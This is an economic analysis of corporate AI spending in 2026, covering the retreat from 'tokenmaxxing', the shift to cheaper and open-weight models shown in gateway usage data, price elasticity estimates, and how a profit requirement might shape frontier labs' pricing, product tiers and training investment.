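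*Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, described the spring fashion for using as many AI tokens as possible. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded employees for using tokens. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was excited to see what "tokenmaxxing startups" would build. Nvidia and OpenAI both earn more when customers use more tokens.

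AI bills soon exceeded budgets. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told O'Brien that her large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 a month per developer, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month, and doubling every two months would multiply that by 64 within a year. At the one firm with published records, a software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer also doubled about every two months, growing twentyfold in nine months.

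Some of the more extreme spending reports deserve less trust. Futurism mentions an employee who spent over $150,000 a month on tokens and a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. That company's spending would have equalled about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, which was about $3.9 billion. Futurism also cites Ramp, a corporate spending platform, which found that the heaviest business users spent around $7,500 per employee per month.

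PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report from June, attributes the higher bills to companies moving from chatbots to agents and labs switching from flat subscriptions to billing by the token.

### The summer backlash

Several of the loudest critics had something to sell. Satya Nadella of Microsoft warned that customers of the leading models hand over their own data on top of paying for tokens, while he promoted Microsoft's approach as the alternative. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells data and AI software to American businesses, told CNBC that those businesses were privately "livid" about paying so much for tokens that created no value. Vincent Gusdorf of the credit-rating firm Moody's, who had less at stake, recommended more discipline and told O'Brien that AI makes it very easy to create something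 you don't need.

If Karp is right that the tokens create no value, a firm should stop buying them rather than switch to a cheaper model, because a cheap model that produces nothing useful still wastes money. Wang's complaint more directly supports the case for cheaper models. She said many companies use Anthropic's Opus for everything, even writing emails, and a cheaper model could write those emails just as well.

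Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at Amazon, told Fortune (2026) that the shock over AI bills was a normal stage of adoption. He said early cloud computing customers had also been surprised by their spending before learning to budget for it. Amazon has an interest in that comparison, since cloud customers went on to spend far more.

Firms responded in several ways, only some of which involved a cheaper model. According to PYMNTS, executives set usage caps, asked employees to pick the right tool for each task, and adopted older or open models. Schneider Electric's chief AI officer told Fortune that the company was matching uses to cheaper models more deliberately. FT中文网's *‘We created a monster’* reports that some firms told staff to use open models on the company's own servers. Amazon and Meta dropped their usage leaderboards. Capping usage or dropping a leaderboard reduces the use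 of every model, so a smaller bill does not show that a firm found a cheap model good enough.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Uber cut its cost per AI request by 34% and its cost per session by 52%, partly by running cheaper open-weight models through outside hosts. Its total AI cost has been flat since March. If the saving per session covers the same period, Uber must now be running about twice as many sessions for the same money.

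### Lindy and the surveys

The startup Lindy went further than Uber by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told CNBC that the change would save millions of dollars, according to Quartz (2026). In a post quoted by the investor Tunguz, Crivello wrote that performance had also improved on many of Lindy's core uses.

If he is right, Claude failed the buyer's test at Lindy before anyone considered its price. But this is a founder's account of his own decision, and it gives no error rates. Lindy also had an unusually strong motive to switch, because a company that builds AI products pays for tokens every time a customer uses them. An insurer that uses AI to draft letters has less to gain from switching.

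Surveys cover more typical firms, but they record concerns and plans more than actual switching. The accounting firm EY asked senior leaders at American organisations that invest in AI about token costs. TechInformed reports that over 80% said their organisations were concerned, while about 65% said they monitored use and had clear limits on spending. EY found no broad retreat from AI, but among those whose organisations used token-based tools, 98% said the costs had made them reconsider some part of their approach. A manager who had only discussed who should get access could have said yes.

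The bank UBS also found that corporate AI spending remained strong. LongPort's *UBS Corporate Survey* describes firms sending different tasks to different models, giving low-value requests to small ones, and cutting wasted tokens. Chinese open models were not yet a priority for most large enterprises. In a Gartner survey cited by Inside Retail, three quarters of executives expected their technology budgets to rise in 2026, and nearly half expected double-digit increases. Large firms were evidently trying to get more from their AI budgets, and few were giving up on AI.

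### Tokens moved faster than money

Usage records give a better picture of what customers did. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that connects developers to models from many labs, and it publishes monthly totals. The figures below come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) for July, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) for June, and *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) for May. Each row shows the change from the month before.

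| Month, 2026 | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | +20% | +43% | up almost 20% |
| June | +29% | +27% | flat |
| July | +59% | +37% | −13.6% |

The fall in average prices fits the timing of the backlash. In May, customers were still moving to more expensive models, but by July they were moving to cheaper ones. Vercel calculated that the average price would hardly have changed in July if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the fall came from their choice of models. Some customers switched to cheaper models from the same lab. At OpenAI, 85% of the added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell by 42%.

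Money moved much less than tokens did. Open-weight models rose from 11% of the gateway's tokens in April to 36% in July, but they still received only 8.6% of spending. The four largest frontier labs saw their combined share of spending fall to 89%, after at least seven months at 93% or more. Because total spending was growing so fast, their income through the gateway still rose. If their share in June was 93%, the change was

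1.37 × 0.89 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.31

or an increase of about 31% in one month.

DeepSeek took most of the token share that Google lost, rising from under 1% in April to a quarter in July while Google fell from nearly 40% to 11%. But DeepSeek's share of spending barely changed, so it probably displaced Google's cheaper models rather than any lab's best one. The open-weight models that did gain spending were Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which are built for long agent work and cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. Older Kimi models lost little traffic, so Vercel concludes that the demand for Kimi K3 was new, but K3 could still have taken traffic from other labs.

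The median team's cost per token fell by only 2.9%, but a quarter of teams cut theirs by more than 30%. Those teams had typically been paying well above the average. Another quarter, which had typically been paying less than average, saw their cost per token rise by at least 20%. Chance explains some of this, since a team with an unusually expensive month will often have a more ordinary one next. But the pattern also suggests that some buyers of very cheap models had found them inadequate.

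OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models, has a longer record. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that between early January and late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84%. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% at the start of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of the money.

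Shares of tokens can be a misleading guide to shares of revenue. Selland (2026) found in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* that about 80% of OpenRouter's volume went to models priced under $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more. If the cheap models charged 20 cents on average, customers would spend about $16 on them and at least $16.50 on the expensive ones for every 100 million tokens used on OpenRouter.

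The 84% fall in price also overstates how far customers traded down. Agents sent 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. Agents resend a lot of text, which can be cached, and an uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one. If input costs $1 per million tokens uncached and 12.5 cents cached, raising the cached share from 50% to 90% lowers the average price from about 56 cents to 21 cents, a drop of 62% with no change in the models used or the labs' prices.

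OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue, whose study of open models appears below, put it at just under 1% of all spending on inference in 2025. Its customers are mainly app developers, often at young companies, who have chosen a service designed for switching between models. The data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and contracts that large firms sign directly with a lab. A firm that buys Claude from Anthropic and sends only its cheap work through OpenRouter would appear in these figures to have abandoned frontier models.

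Vercel's and OpenRouter's data differ on the size of the shift. In June, open-weight models handled 65% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Inside Retail, but 29% of Vercel's. Vercel counts only four open-weight labs, which explains some of the gap. The rest is presumably because the two services have different customers, and either group may differ just as much from a typical bank or hospital.

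### Why a lower price can raise the bill

If cheaper tokens lead customers to buy many more of them, total spending can rise even as everyone economises. Economists measure this response with the *price elasticity of demand*:

elasticity = percentage change in quantity ÷ percentage change in price

It is normally negative, because people buy more when the price falls. For large changes, the usual formula is

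new quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

The table shows what happens when the price halves.

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.4 times as many | falls 29% |
| −1 | twice as many | unchanged |
| −1.11 | 2.2 times as many | rises 8% |
| −2 | four times as many | doubles |

Uber's flat bill is what an elasticity of −1 looks like, although its AI use might have grown anyway.

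Investors in AI hope for the outcome in the bottom row. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices within hours of each other, and Anthropic said its new Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported for Axios that usage was increasing dramatically as prices fell. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had told its clients that total AI spending was rising too. Mills calls this the Jevons paradox, meaning that people use more of a resource when it gets cheaper. The paradox proper is the stronger claim that greater efficiency increases total consumption of the resource. In a competitive market, this happens only if demand is more elastic than −1.

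*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used OpenRouter's daily figures on prices and tokens to estimate how price affects usage. A simple comparison of models on the same day gave a price elasticity of −0.55. That figure is unreliable because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides some of the effect of price.

To remove differences in quality, the paper compared companies that host the same open-weight model. Among these hosts, a 1% lower price went with about 1.08% more usage, or 1.11% after also allowing for lasting differences between hosts. The margin of error around the 1.11% figure runs from about 0.7% to 1.5%. A price cut raises revenue only if usage grows by a larger percentage than the price falls, so it is not clear that a host's revenue rises at all when it cuts its price.

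Even −1.11 overstates how much the whole market responds to price. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens, and one cuts its price by 10% and sells 112. If it took the extra 12 from its rival, total use has not changed and total spending has fallen. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response may not reflect customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that demand for the market as a whole is less elastic than −1 in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run, because firms need time to find new uses for cheaper AI.

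*State of AI* (2026), an earlier analysis of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, reported a much smaller response. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the analysis compared different models with one another, so it has the same problem as Demirer's first estimate. It shows that expensive models have many users without measuring how those users would react to a price cut.

The events of 2026 can't settle the long-run figure, because too much changed at once. Labs changed how they billed customers, and customers set new budgets. Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, when some firms were already looking for savings. The September price cuts came with new models, so customers who bought more may have wanted the better model, the lower price or both. Nobody ran an experiment that gave some randomly chosen firms a strict budget and left others alone. In Vercel's July data, the average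 price fell because of the choices customers made, so the lower average can't explain those choices.

The later evidence on spending is mixed. OpenRouter found that weekly spending had not kept pace with token use since early October, and suggested customers may have begun to manage costs more urgently. OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed in the two months after its price cut, while Anthropic's sales grew strongly in a quarter when its prices were falling.

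More customer spending would not necessarily mean more profit. If a frontier lab that keeps 60 cents of each dollar after inference, as in the earlier example, halved its price, an elasticity of −1.11 would raise its revenue by 8%, but it would have to serve 2.2 times as many tokens. Unless inference also became cheaper, for each dollar of original sales it would keep about 22 cents instead of 60.

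### Buying better models instead of cheaper ones

Many customers used falling prices to get a better model for the same money. Demirer and colleagues ranked every token on OpenRouter by the benchmark score of the model that handled it. The median score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year, when the best models scored just over 0.7. The average price of input stayed near $1 per million tokens. The later journal version of the study, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes this as consistent with firms buying "better, not just cheaper, AI".

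Few of those tokens came from the very best models. At the end of 2025, nine in ten came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. Demand for quality varied with the work, with an average score of 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings but only 16 cents for legal work. Much of the legal traffic may have been casual questions or bulk sorting of documents. If not, some buyers were overlooking how expensive a legal mistake can be.

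New frontier models mostly took customers from older models by the same lab. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, and popular models from other labs were barely affected. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, added traffic without visibly taking it from other models. Demirer and colleagues looked only at the 20 days or so around each release, so they would have missed customers who took months to switch. Still, this suggests that cheap models attracted a good deal of work that nobody had been paying to run on a frontier model.

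Customers still preferred quality after the 2026 backlash. In July, Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway while handling 30% of the tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times that of its rivals. In coding, it received over 80% of spending, although DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the volume. Customers had few cheap Claude models to choose from at the time, because Haiku 4.5 cost over two thirds of the gateway's average price and the much cheaper Haiku 5.5 was not yet on sale.

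Some customers who paid for quality still chose models below the top one. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the gateway, or about a fifth of Anthropic's share, while the less expensive Opus 4.8 accounted for more. Fable 5 made up a smaller share of Anthropic spending among Ramp's customers. Citing Ramp's data, Tunguz reports that a month after launch, the model accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens they bought and 11% of their spending on Anthropic. Fable 5 cost nearly twice as much per token as the other Claude models these firms used, and most of them evidently decided that the cheaper models were good enough.

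Frontier labs could also take customers from one another. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in about two and a half years, according to PlayGround.ru's *GPT-6 Astra помогла OpenAI впервые за 2,5 года обойти Anthropic*. PlayGround.ru mainly covers games and is a weak source for this. Such a shift would move money between frontier labs, not to cheap models. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the cheap GLM 5.3 Flash in the top three by tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's middle tier, was fourth.

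### Why some buyers did not switch

Before the backlash, customers used open models much less than price and benchmark scores would predict. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and more than 95% of its revenue. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average but scored only modestly better, and frontier open models usually caught up with them within months.

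To estimate what this cost customers, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that were more expensive and scored lower than an available open one, then calculated the saving if all their users had switched. Average prices would have fallen by over 70%. Applying this to the whole market gave a saving of $24.8 billion in 2025, and other methods gave between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

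The estimate assumes that a model with a higher benchmark score is at least as good for the buyer's own work, which is often untrue. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on web programming but failed all the professional tax tasks. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this limit and say they could not measure everything customers may value. The $24.8 billion therefore includes both wasted spending and spending that customers had good reason to make, in unknown proportions.

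Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from under a third in early December 2025 to over three quarters a year later. OpenRouter attributes this to open models becoming capable of agent work during 2026. The platform's traffic also grew 25-fold, so most of the change could have come from new work, with the customers of 2025 still using the same models as before. Closed models still brought in most of the revenue in December 2026.

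Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may stay with closed models because of switching costs, trust in familiar brands and aversion to foreign models, but they could not separate the effects of these factors. Rules about where data may go are another likely obstacle to switching. A strict value test would affect each of these factors differently.

Of the reasons customers stay with one model, habit is the easiest to remove. In mid-2025, over half of the firms using Microsoft's Azure service relied on a single model in any given month, according to Demirer and colleagues, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. Few firms were choosing a model for each task. By July 2026, three in four of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway had changed at least a tenth of their mix of models within a month. The two groups are very different, but a manager who has to justify each bill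 will at least ask whether there is a cheaper option.

Switching models costs money, and a value test would have to count that expense. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 a month on a closed model and an equally good open one costs 84% less. If testing the new model and adapting the firm's software takes $50,000 of staff time, the firm would need about six months to recover the money, and by then a better model will probably be on sale. A firm that spends $1 million a month would recover the same $50,000 in about two days. A value test should therefore lead the largest spenders to switch first.

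Integration cannot be the whole explanation, though, because switching models on Vercel's gateway means changing one line of code, and Anthropic still received most of the money. A three-week suspension of Fable 5 under export controls also suggests that customers can move easily. When the model returned on 1 July, its daily volume soon matched the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Some of the earlier users had presumably found a substitute and kept it, while new customers still thought Fable worth its price.

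A good value test would take trust in a model into account, because trust is partly a judgement about errors. A bank that has used one model for a year knows roughly how often it fails. The bank would have to check hundreds of outputs to learn the same about a cheaper model. If errors would do the bank serious harm, staying with the known model can be the right decision even when the cheaper one scores better on public tests.

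Data rules would mostly remain too, but they do not always favour the American labs. A firm can run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's on its own servers or with an American host, without sending data to China. An open model may even be safer for a company that shares Nadella's worry about giving its data to the leading labs.

The best open models are Chinese, and that drawback is harder to put a dollar figure on. Some buyers may be forbidden to use them, however much they would save. Others fear political trouble or losing access later, although a downloaded model is hard to withdraw, and customers can lose access to American models too, as they did when Fable 5 was suspended. Buyers who will only use American open-weight models have to accept weaker ones, since the best, Amazon's Ergo, is further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

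## What a profit requirement would do to labs and to frontier training

In 2026, buyers compared what AI was worth to them with what the labs charged. Investors who insisted on profit would put pressure on those prices. Many people expect that labs would respond by charging more, which a lab can do only if its model is far enough ahead of the cheaper ones.

### Passing costs on to buyers

Economists have a standard way to describe products that everyone ranks in the same order but values differently. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, gave each buyer a number θ (theta), the amount that buyer would pay for one more unit of quality. Someone who buys a product of quality q at price p gains

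θq − p

and picks the product with the largest gain, or buys nothing if every gain would be negative. A lawyer drafting a merger agreement has a high θ for AI, and someone who wants a birthday poem has a low one.

Suppose a buyer's gain from a model is θ times its quality, minus its price, and θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across buyers. A frontier model has quality 10 and is priced at 2, and a cheaper model has quality 8 and is priced at 1. Buyers gain equally from the two when 10θ − 2 = 8θ − 1, or θ = 0.5. The half of buyers with a higher θ choose the frontier model, which brings in revenue of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Another 37.5% choose the cheaper model, which brings in 0.375, and the rest buy neither.

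Now the frontier lab raises its price to 2.4 to cover its costs. The table shows the result, and what would have happened if the cheaper model's quality were only 6.

| Cheaper model's quality | Frontier price | Buyers choosing the frontier model | Frontier revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 30% | 0.72 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 75% | 1.50 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 65% | 1.56 |

A 20% price rise cuts the lab's revenue by 28% when the gap in quality is narrow, but raises it by 4% when the gap is twice as wide.

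Profit also depends on the cost of serving customers, which falls when there are fewer of them. If serving each buyer costs 1, the price rise cuts the surplus over inference costs from 0.50 to 0.42 when the gap is narrow and raises it from 0.75 to 0.91 when the gap is wide. In the narrow case, 2 was already the most profitable price. The training cost is sunk, so it does not change which price is most profitable. A profit requirement gives a lab reason to raise prices only if it had been charging less than the most profitable price, for example to win customers it hoped to keep.

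The example assumes that the cheaper model's price stays at 1. That is reasonable for an open-weight model, because many hosts offer it and competition keeps its price close to inference cost. *Better Product at Same Cost, Lower Sales and Lower Welfare* (Balan and Deltas, 2012) analyses a market like this, with one high-quality firm facing many competing sellers of a worse product. A single company that controlled the cheaper model would probably raise its price when the frontier lab did. If it had no serving costs, it would earn the most by charging 40% of the frontier price, so it would raise its price from 0.80 to 0.96 when the frontier lab went from 2 to 2.4. The frontier lab would then lose 16% of its revenue.

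A cheaper model limits what a lab can charge for a frontier model, even to buyers who never switch. In the example, the buyer willing to pay the most would pay up to 10 for the frontier model if nothing else were on sale, but no more than 3 when a model of quality 8 is available for 1. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same effect in China, where, according to industry reports, DeepSeek has set the general level of prices since early 2025, including for customers who stayed with other providers.

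In the table, the frontier lab does better when its rival is worse. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, found that the rival can also gain from a wider gap. In their model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose their quality, then set prices. When the better product improves, both firms earn more because they compete less on price when their products differ more. By their formulas for products of fairly similar quality, raising the top quality from 10 to 12 against a rival at 8 increases the top firm's revenue by two thirds and doubles the rival's. Shaked and Sutton assume that quality costs nothing to produce, so their result doesn't show whether the extra revenue would cover a lab's training costs.

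### The labs' options

A lab under pressure to make a profit could raise its prices, sell cheaper tiers, keep its best model for the most valuable work, train less often or merge with a rival. When Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, Forrester, a technology research firm, predicted in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that subsidised prices would have to rise under investors' scrutiny. It also expected Anthropic to put cost efficiency ahead of capability in the near term in its programming tool, Claude Code, which might limit the tool's use in large companies.

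So far, Anthropic has improved cost and capability together. Fable 5.2 is more capable than the company's top model in July and costs a fifth less per token. Forrester was right that cost would become a priority, but has so far been wrong that prices for metered use would rise. The forecast has not been fully tested, though, because Anthropic's shares began trading only in November.

Anthropic's legal form also weakens the pressure for profit. According to its prospectus, it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty gives its directors a legal reason to turn down some profitable choices, in addition to the limits that the founders' votes place on what shareholders can force the company to do.

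Cheaper tiers bring in customers who would not pay the frontier price, but they also draw away customers who would. Mussa and Rosen showed that a seller without rivals deals with this by making the cheap version worse than it needs to be. Suppose a lab sells quality 10 to keen buyers, with θ = 1, and quality 8 to an equal number of casual buyers, with θ = 0.3, where θ is the value a buyer places on each unit of quality.

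- Casual buyers will pay 2.4 for quality 8. At that price, a keen buyer would gain 5.6 from the cheap tier, so the lab can charge at most 4.4 for the frontier model.
- If the lab cuts the cheap tier to quality 5, casual buyers will pay only 1.5. A keen buyer would now gain just 3.5 from it, so the frontier price can rise to 6.5.

The lab loses 0.9 on each casual buyer and gains 2.1 on each keen one.

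An outside rival removes the lab's reason to make its cheap tier worse. If another company sells a model of quality 8 at a price of 1, a keen buyer gains 7 by buying it, so the lab cannot charge more than 3 for its frontier model, however bad its own cheap tier is. Casual buyers would pay at most 0.1 for a model of quality 5. The lab does better to offer a good cheap tier and keep the customer, which fits Anthropic's decision to let Opus 5.5 undercut Fable.

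This kind of competition is good for buyers of cheaper models, but it may reduce investment in the best one. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, studied goods such as software, where a firm pays to develop its best version and can then make weaker versions at no extra cost. When several firms compete, the price of the second-best quality falls to zero, so a firm that invests heavily and comes second earns nothing. The leader can charge only for how much better its product is than the second-best. Under competition in their model, the best product is always worse than the one a monopolist would build, although more buyers get the best version available.

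The AI market differs from their economic model in two ways. Answering requests costs money, so competition pushes the price of second-best models towards the cost of inference rather than zero. The firms in their model also invest only once and simultaneously, while AI labs train new models every few months and can react to one another. Even so, the reasoning suggests that a market full of good cheap models could benefit buyers more than it rewards frontier training.

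#### Selling the best model to fewer people

A lab could reserve its best model for the buyers who value it most. In the first example, selling only to the top tenth would allow a price of 2.8, but revenue would fall from 1.0 to 0.28. Restricting sales this way makes sense only if the lab is short of chips or the model is very expensive to run. A lab with only enough chips to serve a tenth of buyers would earn more by charging each of them 2.8 instead of 2.

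In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) expects frontier models to become a luxury product. He projects that the cost of one frontier training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18–38 billion in 2030. Frontier labs would have to recover that cost from a minority of customers with unusually demanding work, such as new science or heavily regulated decisions. Cheap open models would handle routine programming and drafting.

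A minority of customers could be enough to fund frontier training. If a lab kept 60 cents of each dollar after inference, as in the earlier example, it would need $30 billion of sales to recover an $18 billion training run and $63 billion to recover a $38 billion one. Anthropic's annualised revenue was already $81 billion in October, though a single run is only part of what a lab spends on research. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses now each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. These customers would have to keep paying high prices while cheaper models improved, and Matsuoka treats whether they would as one of the main uncertainties.

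#### Training less often, or spending less each time

GPT-5 did not have enough time to repay its training cost. Longer gaps between models would give each one that time, but a lab that slows down alone lets its rivals catch up. In the first example, if the gap in quality narrows from 4 to 2, the most revenue the frontier lab can earn at any price falls from 1.56 to 1.13. Labs could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement might break competition law. Anthropic's releases show little sign of slowing, since Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Fable 5.1.

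A lab could keep its schedule and spend less on each model. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) calculates how much a lab should spend on training if it cares only about profit. The paper assumes that each potential customer will pay nothing for a model below some minimum quality. More training raises quality, with diminishing returns, and a bigger model costs more to run. The lab stops when the next dollar of training would bring in less than a dollar of profit.

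Under the model's default assumption about demand, labs now spend more on training than would maximise profit. Current spending makes sense only if the amount buyers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality, which is close to the most favourable case the model allows. If labs run short of training data or chips stop improving, this level of spending does not make sense at all.

Hao and Merrill's formulas also give a rough limit on how fast spending should grow. Matsuoka's lower projection assumes that labs use 2.5 times as much computing power for each year's frontier run while the cost of computing falls by 25% a year, so spending on each run rises by about 88% a year. Under Hao and Merrill's default assumption, the same fall in computing costs would justify an annual rise of only about 33%. With the level of demand needed to justify current spending, it would justify about 58%. Better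 training methods, or chips cheaper than Matsuoka expects, could change these figures.

Hao and Merrill leave out competition, which can force a lab to spend money just to stay ahead, and anything a lab earns from a model other than by selling its output. Their result is a reasonable guide to what an investor interested only in sales would fund, but it doesn't show that today's labs are behaving irrationally.

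#### Merging, or renting out the chips

Shaked and Sutton's model also implies that labs have a reason to merge. If three or more firms enter the market, at least two of them choose the highest possible quality and compete its price down to zero, so no firm earns anything. If entering costs money, only two firms enter. Three evenly matched labs would therefore gain a great deal if two of them merged, though competition authorities would probably examine the merger closely. Real AI models are less alike than the firms' products in this case, and a buyer may prefer one lab for programming and another for research, which is why Amodei expects three or four labs to survive.

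A lab can instead join a company from another industry, as xAI did when it became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. This gives the lab a richer owner without reducing the number of competitors.

Some companies that train models have found that their chips earn money more reliably than their models do. Matsuoka describes Meta's plan to sell spare computing capacity and xAI's lease of an entire data centre, with over 200,000 chips, to its competitor Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. xAI still develops models, but selling them is hard. Mills reports that when xAI released Grok 4.7 at a low price in September, rivals' new models eliminated much of its price advantage within 24 hours.

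### Cheap entrants that move upmarket

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School used steel as one of his main examples of how well-run companies lose to makers of inferior products. Small mills that melted scrap could at first make only reinforcing bars, the least profitable product in the industry. The large mills willingly gave up that business because dropping it raised their average profit margin. The small mills then learned to make better steel and moved on to thicker bars, beams and eventually sheet. The large mills gave up each product for the same sensible reason, until they had little left.

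In the AI version of Christensen's story, cheap models start by sorting documents and writing emails, then take over routine programming and later the work of agents. The rise of open-weight models on OpenRouter during 2026, as they became capable of agent work, looks much like this. Christensen also thought that products often improve faster than customers' needs grow, so leading firms end up offering more than most buyers can use. This is close to the claim that a cheaper model is good enough for most tasks.

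The comparison with steel is flawed because frontier labs still sell cheap models. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost less than many open-weight models. The large steel mills needed a different kind of plant to make cheap bars profitably, but a frontier lab can use its best model to train a small one and run it on chips it already rents. AI buyers may also keep wanting better models, whereas builders need much the same reinforcing bar every year.

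This protects a lab's customer base more than its revenue. A customer who moves from GPT-6 Astra to Luna would have to send OpenAI a hundred times as much input to spend the same amount on it. Christensen's large mills retreated because low-end sales could not cover their costs, and a lab that follows its customers to cheaper models faces the same problem. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that companies which depend mostly on selling access to models are the most exposed. They could lose their margins before they build other advantages, such as their own data or closer ties with customers.

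### Reasons to train a model that sales will not repay

A company deciding whether to train a model for sale has to apply the lifetime test in advance using expected sales, as *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) assumes. Good cheap models can make a frontier model fail this test by lowering its price, usage or both. But the test counts only what customers pay, and the model may be valuable to its owner in other ways.

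#### Using the model to build the next one

Frontier labs are already among the heaviest users of their own models. Anthropic reports in its prospectus that Claude writes 90% of the company's code (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, a broader measure than its share of the code. By November, Anthropic said a drastic acceleration driven by AI was imminent (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026).

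In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at "closing the loop", which means having AI do the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the company's core business plan. OpenAI has similar hopes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) cites Altman's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

A model that did a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 research and development at no cost would have saved the company $1.9 billion, even if the model had no customers. That is more than Matsuoka's estimate for a frontier training run in 2026. The real saving would be smaller, because much of a research budget pays for computing, and faster programming does not make experiments cheaper to run. A lab might also use the help to do more research and save no money.

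A lab has more reason than its customers to use the best model for a given task, because it pays the inference cost rather than the list price. In the earlier break-even example, a customer should choose the frontier model if a mistake costs more than $5.60. If inference makes up 40% of both prices, the lab's threshold is $2.24. This advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because the lab then gives up a sale for each answer it generates for its own use.

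Using a model in-house to build a better one postpones the test of whether it is worth its cost, because it pays for itself only if the better model eventually earns money. Investors who demand a profit this year would give the lab little credit for such a model, while more patient investors might fund it even if current sales were weak. Anthropic and OpenAI are in effect asking for patient investors, so a lab that relies on this plan still depends on expectations of future earnings.

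The plan also gives labs a reason to sell less. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that labs would train a large model, use it to teach cheaper ones and sell only those, partly because the large one would be uneconomic to serve and partly to stop rivals from copying it. Twenty people are too few to show much about the whole field. Some interviewees also pointed to pressures in the other direction, including the need to earn money from new abilities, which a profit requirement would increase.

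#### Money from other businesses

Google, Meta and Amazon can pay for their models with profits from other businesses. They may still gain from a model that loses money. For example, a good model might keep people using Google's search engine, and a free one may bring customers to Amazon's cloud, where they pay for computing.

Investors would also find it hard to apply a profit test to these models. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that Meta, like Google, does not disclose what its AI research unit earns. Matsuoka puts Meta's 2026 investment programme at $125 billion to $145 billion. Shareholders can see total spending and object to it, but they cannot distinguish a loss on models from an investment that protects advertising. Meta's move into renting out capacity suggests that even a company with large profits elsewhere wants its AI spending to bring in some money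 directly.

#### Money from governments

Governments can fund computing without expecting a return from sales. Matsuoka puts national supercomputers in a separate category because they belong to public institutions with a mission and a budget. His examples include Doudna, at an American national laboratory, and Japan's Fugaku line. Matsuoka works at RIKEN, which runs Fugaku, so he has a professional interest in the case for public computing.

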